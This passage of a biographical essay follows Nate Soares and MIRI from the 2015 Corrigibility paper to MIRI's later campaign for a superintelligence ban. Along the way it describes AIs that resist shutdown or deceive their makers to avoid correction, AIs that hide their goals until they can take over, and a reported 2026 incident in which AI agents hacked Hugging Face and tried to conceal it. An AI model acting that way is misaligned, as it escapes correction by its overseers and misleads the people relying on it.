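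Soares later divided the work into three tasks: building an AI that reliably pursues any goal at all, even one as simple as making as much diamond as possible; building one that helps people correct its flaws; and building one that can safely learn human values from data. He said he would not know how to write the diamond-making program even with unlimited computing power. One reason is that an AI's picture of the world changes as it learns. If its programmers define diamond in terms of carbon atoms and the AI then discovers that atoms have nuclei, it must work out that a nucleus with six protons is what they meant by carbon, and not search the universe for some other "true carbon".

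The 2015 paper "Corrigibility", with Soares as its primary author, is about the second task. An AI pursuing a goal has a reason to resist being switched off or reprogrammed, because either would make it less likely to achieve that goal. The paper explores how to design an AI that lets its makers correct it anyway, and does not deceive or manipulate them to avoid correction. Soares thought this important because programmers rarely get software right on the first try. He acknowledged that the paper's mathematical models captured only a small part of the problem.

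Soares also put together a research guide for students who wanted to learn the subject, with a route much like the one he had just taken. He attended six conferences during the year, including the one in Puerto Rico, and spoke at three.

Soares gave two counts of the year's papers that do not match. In April 2015 he said he was the main author of nine out of twelve. At the end of May, in his introduction as director, he wrote that he had produced a dozen papers, "half as primary author". He may have changed how he counted jointly written papers, but he did not explain the difference. ITIF's *Nate Soares*, a speaker biography from a Washington think tank, calls him the primary author of most of the technical agenda, but this does not settle the matter because speakers usually supply their own biographies. Either number is high for someone who had started learning the mathematics less than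 two years earlier, though most of MIRI's output at the time was technical reports that no journal had reviewed.

### Succeeding Luke Muehlhauser

On May 6, 2015, Muehlhauser (2015) announced in *A fond farewell and a new Executive Director* that he was leaving for a research post at GiveWell. He gave his love of research as the reason. He had been reluctant to give up a research position when the board asked him to run MIRI in 2011. Soares, who had been on the staff for 14 months, was moving from research to management to succeed him.

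Muehlhauser and the rest of the board supported Soares unanimously. The announcement praised his technical ability, work ethic, clear communication and strategic thinking, and how quickly he picked up new skills. As expected of a farewell letter to donors, it does not list his weaknesses. It also does not mention any other candidates. Krakovna (2015), in *MIRI’s New Executive Director*, welcomed the appointment on behalf of the Future of Life Institute, whose staff had worked closely with MIRI. Muehlhauser (2015), in *June 2015 Newsletter*, confirmed that the handover took place on June 1.

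Soares had never held a professional leadership role, though he had led a student robotics team, managed two volunteer theaters, presided over an entrepreneurs' club and helped found start-ups. Muehlhauser spent the last weeks before the handover passing on what he had learned and promised to remain a close adviser. Soares had designed his system of government mostly from models he had built himself, but one lesson he took from Muehlhauser was to rely less on such models and more on advice from people who had already succeeded at something similar.

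Soares expected to think far less about specific mathematical problems as director. Muehlhauser had warned that MIRI would need more researchers as Soares moved out of research.

### Plans for a larger team

Soares's first priority was to enlarge the research team. A fourth researcher, Jessica Taylor, was due to start in August 2015, and he thought it quite plausible that MIRI would hire a handful more before the end of the year. MIRI held six introductory workshops between May and August, each on one topic from the technical agenda. It was also helping the Center for Applied Rationality, a nonprofit that teaches reasoning skills, run a summer program for people who wanted to learn alignment research. MIRI had found Soares in the same way, by bringing promising people together to work on a problem and seeing how they did.

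The other main change would be "more engagement with the academic mainstream", although Soares thought Muehlhauser would probably have done the same. Journals had rejected several of MIRI's papers because of what he called their "weird AI motivation". He expected fewer such rejections now that Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and the Puerto Rico conference had made the subject more respectable. In *Taking the reins at MIRI* (So8res, 2015), his introductory post on LessWrong, he said he hoped to keep the community's support as MIRI moved toward the mainstream.

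The plan for more contact with academia depended on adding staff, because three researchers were already running workshops, assessing recruits, attending conferences, doing research, writing it up and trying to get it published. Soares therefore expected about the same output in 2015 as in 2014, and more and better publications from 2016. His measures of success included the size of the team, papers in prestigious journals, and the number of people outside MIRI who had produced a technical result.

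One questioner doubted that more research of this kind would be good, because MIRI's work might be irrelevant if AI developed by trial and error, or its published ideas might help somebody else build a dangerous AI. Soares agreed that the second risk was real. For example, MIRI was studying logical uncertainty, or how to assign probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or disproved, and he thought a good theory of it would quite likely bring advanced AI sooner. But he would rather have ten years and systems built on solid foundations than twenty years and systems built from "19 years of hacks and 1 year of patches".

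His reason was that AI would almost certainly turn out badly by default, so research that sped it up would mostly bring a disaster forward and would seldom cause one. Someone who thought developers had a fair chance of making AI safe without MIRI's theory would reject that trade, as would someone who expected governments to use the extra ten years to coordinate.

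## How readers took the account, and how Soares's views changed later

Most commenters on *On saving the world* liked it, and several recognized themselves in it. One had tried to create a religion in high school because the existing ones seemed to be failed attempts at making people happy. They then settled for nursing, and found philosophy and the LessWrong community about ten years later. In June 2015, a questioner on the Effective Altruism Forum told Soares that they had given up a plan like his, to change the world through economic and political influence, to focus on existential risk.

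One commenter was most impressed by the line about a million people trying. Saving the world had never seemed like a coherent goal to them, but being one of a million people working on a problem was less frightening. Another found saving the world completely unmotivating and was simply curious about people who felt otherwise. A third admitted to being so invested in Soares as the hero of the story that rejecting his ideas would feel like denying that he was the hero. This commenter may have been joking, but Soares does devote much more of the essay to himself than to the evidence on AI. The essay's readers were also regulars on Yudkowsky's forum, so their approval is weak evidence of how outsiders would have taken it.

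### Arrogance, communism and the missing design

One commenter called the post "uncomfortably arrogant". Soares replied that he was voicing past beliefs without endorsing them. He said his arrogance had diminished in recent years, though he kept some for attempting hard problems, and he asked for specific places where he overrated his abilities or importance. Nobody in the thread named one. Two readers defended arrogance. One said it had first interested them in Yudkowsky, and the other thought it worked well combined with constant self-doubt.

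Soares's answer applies to his teenage self in the essay, but not to everything he says there as an adult. He wrote that he was "still fairly confident" in his system of government, and readers couldn't judge whether that was arrogant without seeing the system.

Another commenter was afraid of idealism because of communism. As a child, this reader had thought communism ought to work, and would have bet time and effort on it as a young adult if no one had tried it yet. The people who did try it were probably no less clever, so the commenter asked why a new design should do better. One person replied that communism also shows how powerful an idea can be. Another replied that communism failed for partly foreseeable reasons, and that the lesson is to take human nature into account. Soares had made that a requirement of his own design, but a designer can try to meet it and still get human nature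 wrong. The warning applies at least as much to friendly AI, since a bad government is easier to replace than a superintelligent machine.

At least half a dozen readers asked for the political ideas Soares had withheld. One suggested a short list of conclusions, arguing that people on LessWrong wouldn't dismiss them out of hand. Others doubted this, and one said that even the Sequences' conclusions would be easy to dismiss if presented as a bare list. Another reader had already said that such a list couldn't be true, important and new at once.

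Soares came closest to an answer in a reply about government and AI. He said he had wanted to convince people to think hard about how to run a government and then start one, as the founders of America did, but regularly and on a small scale. Preferably, these governments would not be tied to territory. One reader asked whether he meant seasteading, or building new settlements at sea. Another had also thought of seasteading, then realized that this was just the kind of misunderstanding Soares worried about. In June 2015, a questioner who had spent a lot of time on similar problems still found the essay "tantalizing and frustrating" and asked for a summary, even a terse one.

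Readers were warmer when So8res announced on LessWrong that month that he was taking over MIRI. One commenter said he was one of the people they most aspired to be like. Another found his posts about how he got there inspiring and wished that more successful people wrote such accounts, but wondered whether identifying with the story had influenced this judgment. A third had expected Muehlhauser to be hard to replace and no longer worried about it. There were only ten comments, mostly congratulations, and no commenter assessed whether a researcher with 14 months on the staff could run an institute.

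### Could someone else follow the same route?

In October 2019 a LessWrong user asked whether Soares, had he been six years younger and discovered the site in 2019, could still have become a MIRI mathematician. The user chose him as an example because he had described his path more openly than anyone else, but warned that Soares might be unusually good at studying or research. As far as the user could tell, MIRI had hired no new mathematicians since mid-2017.

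The user suggested several reasons why the route might have become harder:

- MIRI had a larger research team. It may have filled its basic positions and become choosier, and each additional mathematician may have been worth less to it.
- It had begun new lines of research that called for engineers, so a newcomer like Soares might have joined as an engineer instead.
- It no longer published its research by default, and it had stopped holding the kind of workshop that Soares attended.
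- MIRI had stood for the whole field of AI safety in 2013, but by 2019 it represented one view within it. A recruit had to accept that view as well, and could go to OpenAI or another organization instead.

MIRI also had more money than in 2013, and more people wanted to enter the field. Both should have led to more hiring, which made the lack of new mathematicians more puzzling. Summer programs and internships had partly replaced the workshops.

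The question drew few replies, none of them from MIRI. One came from a reader with a background much like Soares's, who had discovered LessWrong in 2018. This reader concluded that more mathematicians would be nice for MIRI to have but wouldn't help it for a while, and had decided to get a mathematics degree in the meantime. Another commenter thought that quite a few people could produce relevant work occasionally, but very few could do it often enough to justify a full-time job. That is plausible but hard to test in advance, since MIRI learned how much Soares would write only after it hired him.

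In early 2022, the post *Challenges with Breaking into MIRI-Style Research* argued that people who fail at safety research on machine learning, the method behind modern AI, can use the same skills in a well-paid job, while MIRI's kind of theory has few other uses. The post estimated that a newcomer would need savings for 3 to 12 months. Soares had risked much less, since he studied while Google paid him and had something else to go back to. In a comment under his essay, he said that if the December workshop had shown he couldn't do the mathematics, he would have donated to MIRI and spent his time on political reform.

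A commenter on the 2022 post gave a deeper reason for the difficulty: researchers in this area had not agreed on the right questions, skills or standards, so nobody could write a reliable course for it. The commenter wrote that MIRI had tried to produce new theorists through internships and workshops, but "the yields just weren't that great."

Soares's success shows that the route was possible in 2013. Estimating how often it worked would require a count of everyone who tried it, including people who studied the same textbooks, were never invited to a workshop and had no reason to write about it. The closest available figure comes from MIRI's 2013 workshops, which 35 outside and associated researchers attended. MIRI hired two of them, Soares and Fallenstein, the following March. That is about 6%, but it's a poor estimate of a newcomer's chances. The true rate could be higher, because many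 of the 35 had academic careers and may not have wanted a job at MIRI, or lower, because the figure leaves out people who were never invited.

People were still linking to the essay long afterwards, including in Thomas Kwa's October 2023 post on doing research at MIRI and in "My Most Costly Delusion", a March 2026 LessWrong post. These links don't show that anyone had followed the route successfully.

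### What Soares expected in June 2015

Answering questions as the new director, Soares summed up his estimate of when AI would arrive as "I don't know." He gave a 90% interval of "maybe 5 to 80 years", or roughly 2020 to 2095, provided no global catastrophe came first.

He was more definite about what would happen next, and fairly strongly expected a fast takeoff, in which AI would go from about human ability to far beyond it in a short time. Besides a shortage of hardware, he could imagine two things that might prevent this. The operators of all AI systems might remove every incentive to self-improve, which he thought unlikely. He found it more plausible that the first strong AI could prevent intelligence explosions elsewhere without improving itself, though its makers would have to aim for that deliberately.

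Soares also mentioned a recent dinner at which every AI scientist expected a fast takeoff, including some who were very skeptical about the safety problem. He didn't know how to reconcile this with a survey by Bostrom in which only a minority expected one. Another forum user suggested that the first person to speak might have been someone the others respected, and that the rest had agreed with that person.

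Soares gave no number for the probability of extinction. When someone asked how likely humanity, or a good successor species, was to survive the next thousand years, he answered "Not great." So he was already pessimistic about survival when he thought AI might be eighty years away.

He most wanted the next five years to produce a solid theory of how to build a friendly AI given unlimited computing power. He was unsure how much support the field would have by then, and could imagine anything from a fad that had passed to billions of dollars in funding.

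### MIRI's turn to public argument

MIRI cut back its outreach in 2013 to do mathematics. By 2019 it was keeping most of its new research private, and by early 2022 it was publishing much less and had enough money to skip its annual fundraiser. By 2025 it was addressing the public again. *The AI doomers are getting doomier* (2025) quotes Soares as saying he was much more focused on "awareness raising" than on research. That September he and Yudkowsky published a book for general readers, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In the discussion of *MIRI's 2025 fundraiser*, a MIRI representative said the organization was about to try things unlike anything it had done before, and cited the book as evidence that it could succeed at unfamiliar work.

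By October 2026 Soares had also gone from executive director of MIRI to president. Malo Bourgon, previously chief operating officer, is its chief executive, according to the podcast Clearer Thinking.

MIRI's *The Problem* explains the reasons for the turn most clearly. The essay appeared on MIRI's website in February 2025 and on LessWrong that August. Rob Bensinger wrote most of it. Soares reviewed it and is listed as an author on LessWrong, so it is good evidence of what he was willing to endorse, though not of how he would have worded it.

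MIRI argues there that developers grow modern AIs through training rather than designing them piece by piece. Training rewards an AI for its behavior, but that doesn't determine its goals. MIRI compares this to evolution, which selected humans for passing on their genes but gave them a taste for sugar and fat. That taste was a good guide to nutrition until people invented junk food. Similarly, an AI could behave well throughout training and turn out to be pursuing something else once it had more options.

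Soares said in a 2025 interview with Clearer Thinking that an AI wouldn't need to hate people to be dangerous. If it used the world's resources for its own ends and was indifferent to people, he said, they would tend to die as a side effect.

Developers normally fix such problems by trial and error. MIRI doesn't expect this to work for a superintelligence, because the first serious mistake could kill everyone. Tests on weaker AIs also may not show how a stronger one would act when it had a real chance to take over. MIRI thinks that solving alignment could easily take several generations of researchers, and that the world is very unlikely to have that long. It doubts that even a well-funded crash program would succeed, since too few experts could tell a sound proposal from a fatal one.

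It therefore wants a worldwide ban on developing superintelligence until researchers know how to align it. As a first step, it asks governments to build an "off switch". They would identify the companies and projects involved, track the specialized hardware, confine advanced AI work to a limited number of monitored sites, and agree in advance on who could order a shutdown and how.

This reverses Soares's ranking of 2015, when he thought building an aligned AI was slightly more promising than global coordination. His old plan required redesigning governments, while the new approach requires them to agree to stop one technology. But it still depends on political influence, which he said in 2014 that he lacked, and on the institutions he had distrusted since ninth grade. Nothing in the essay suggests that MIRI had come to trust those institutions more. It turned to coordination because it had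 given up on solving alignment in time.

### The dispute over a fast takeoff

Many readers who accepted that AI is dangerous objected to how much *The Problem* relies on a fast takeoff. In the LessWrong discussion, one critic disputed the essay's claim that AI far surpasses people at a task as soon as it can do it at all, and listed chess, essay writing and programming as counterexamples. A defender of the essay conceded that the passage was hyperbolic and proposed a milder version, in which people usually become unable to compete within "just a handful of years".

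The critic replied that those years could matter a great deal. If AIs about as good as human experts exist for three years before any superintelligence does, people can study them and use them for safety work. The critic thought this would make an AI takeover about a third as likely.

Another defender answered that a slow takeoff does not remove the main difficulty, and compared AI to a dragon growing up in a city. Even if the dragon grows slowly, what its keepers learn while it is a harmless baby must still apply the first time it is strong enough to burn the city down. The critic agreed that some risk would remain, but not that failure was likely, arguing that a machine built in America usually works in Australia, so it matters how the new situation differs from the old one.

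The critic has the stronger argument, because the dragon shows only that the step is dangerous, while MIRI's case for a ban depends on the step being almost certainly fatal. The strongest reply is that a capable AI might hide its intentions until it was safe to act on them, which would make this step worse than shipping a machine abroad. The critic accepted that this would be the frightening case but didn't assume it would happen.

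Another critique, *Comments on MIRI's The Problem* (2025), strongly supports the program's off switch but partly disagrees with a long halt. According to *IABIED paradigm confusion and overconfidence*, a critique of the book, Soares and Yudkowsky used to argue from a sudden takeoff. It credits them with trying to make a broader case in the book but says they still sound as if they are thinking in the old way.

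### Forecasts of arrival and of extinction

In *The Problem*, MIRI wrote that it would not rule out AI more capable than any human within a year or two, and would be "moderately surprised" if it were still two decades away. In 2015, Soares's 90% interval for such AI had extended to 2095. The forecasts aren't exactly comparable, since MIRI's is a looser statement by a group, but people in his circle clearly had come to think the late dates much less likely.

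In a separate forecast in the essay, MIRI's research leadership put the chance of extinction at more than 90%, with no date attached, if governments do not respond aggressively and soon.

In October 2026, the journalist Nicholas Thompson asked Soares on a podcast whether he saw more than a 50% chance that humans would not be around in ten years. Soares answered, "More than 50% that we don't have a decade at this point", as Gioino (2026) reported in *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn't added to his 401(k) in a decade*. The forecast is about human survival, but if AI is what he expects to kill everyone, he must also think it more likely than not that a sufficiently powerful AI will exist within the decade.

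He compared his confidence in the outcome to his certainty that he would lose a chess game against Magnus Carlsen, even though he could not predict which piece would deliver checkmate. But he thought the outcome could still be avoided. The comparison applies only once the game has begun, and he wanted governments to prevent it from starting. He said nations should treat a rogue superintelligence as at least as serious a threat as nuclear weapons, and he could imagine supporting air strikes on data centers in Canada if those data centers had a real chance of producing one. With an unlimited budget, he would buy the supply chain for AI chips and stop selling the chips.

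Soares did see some grounds for hope. In July 2026 about 700 of OpenAI's AI agents had hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, and many tried to hide it. He thought the incident had publicly demonstrated parts of his argument without, as far as anyone knew, doing lasting harm. Politicians had also begun to notice the book. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien, 2026) reports that Representative Brad Sherman held the book up in Congress in January. Soares's own unfinished book on government never got that much attention, but a worldwide ban is still a long way off.
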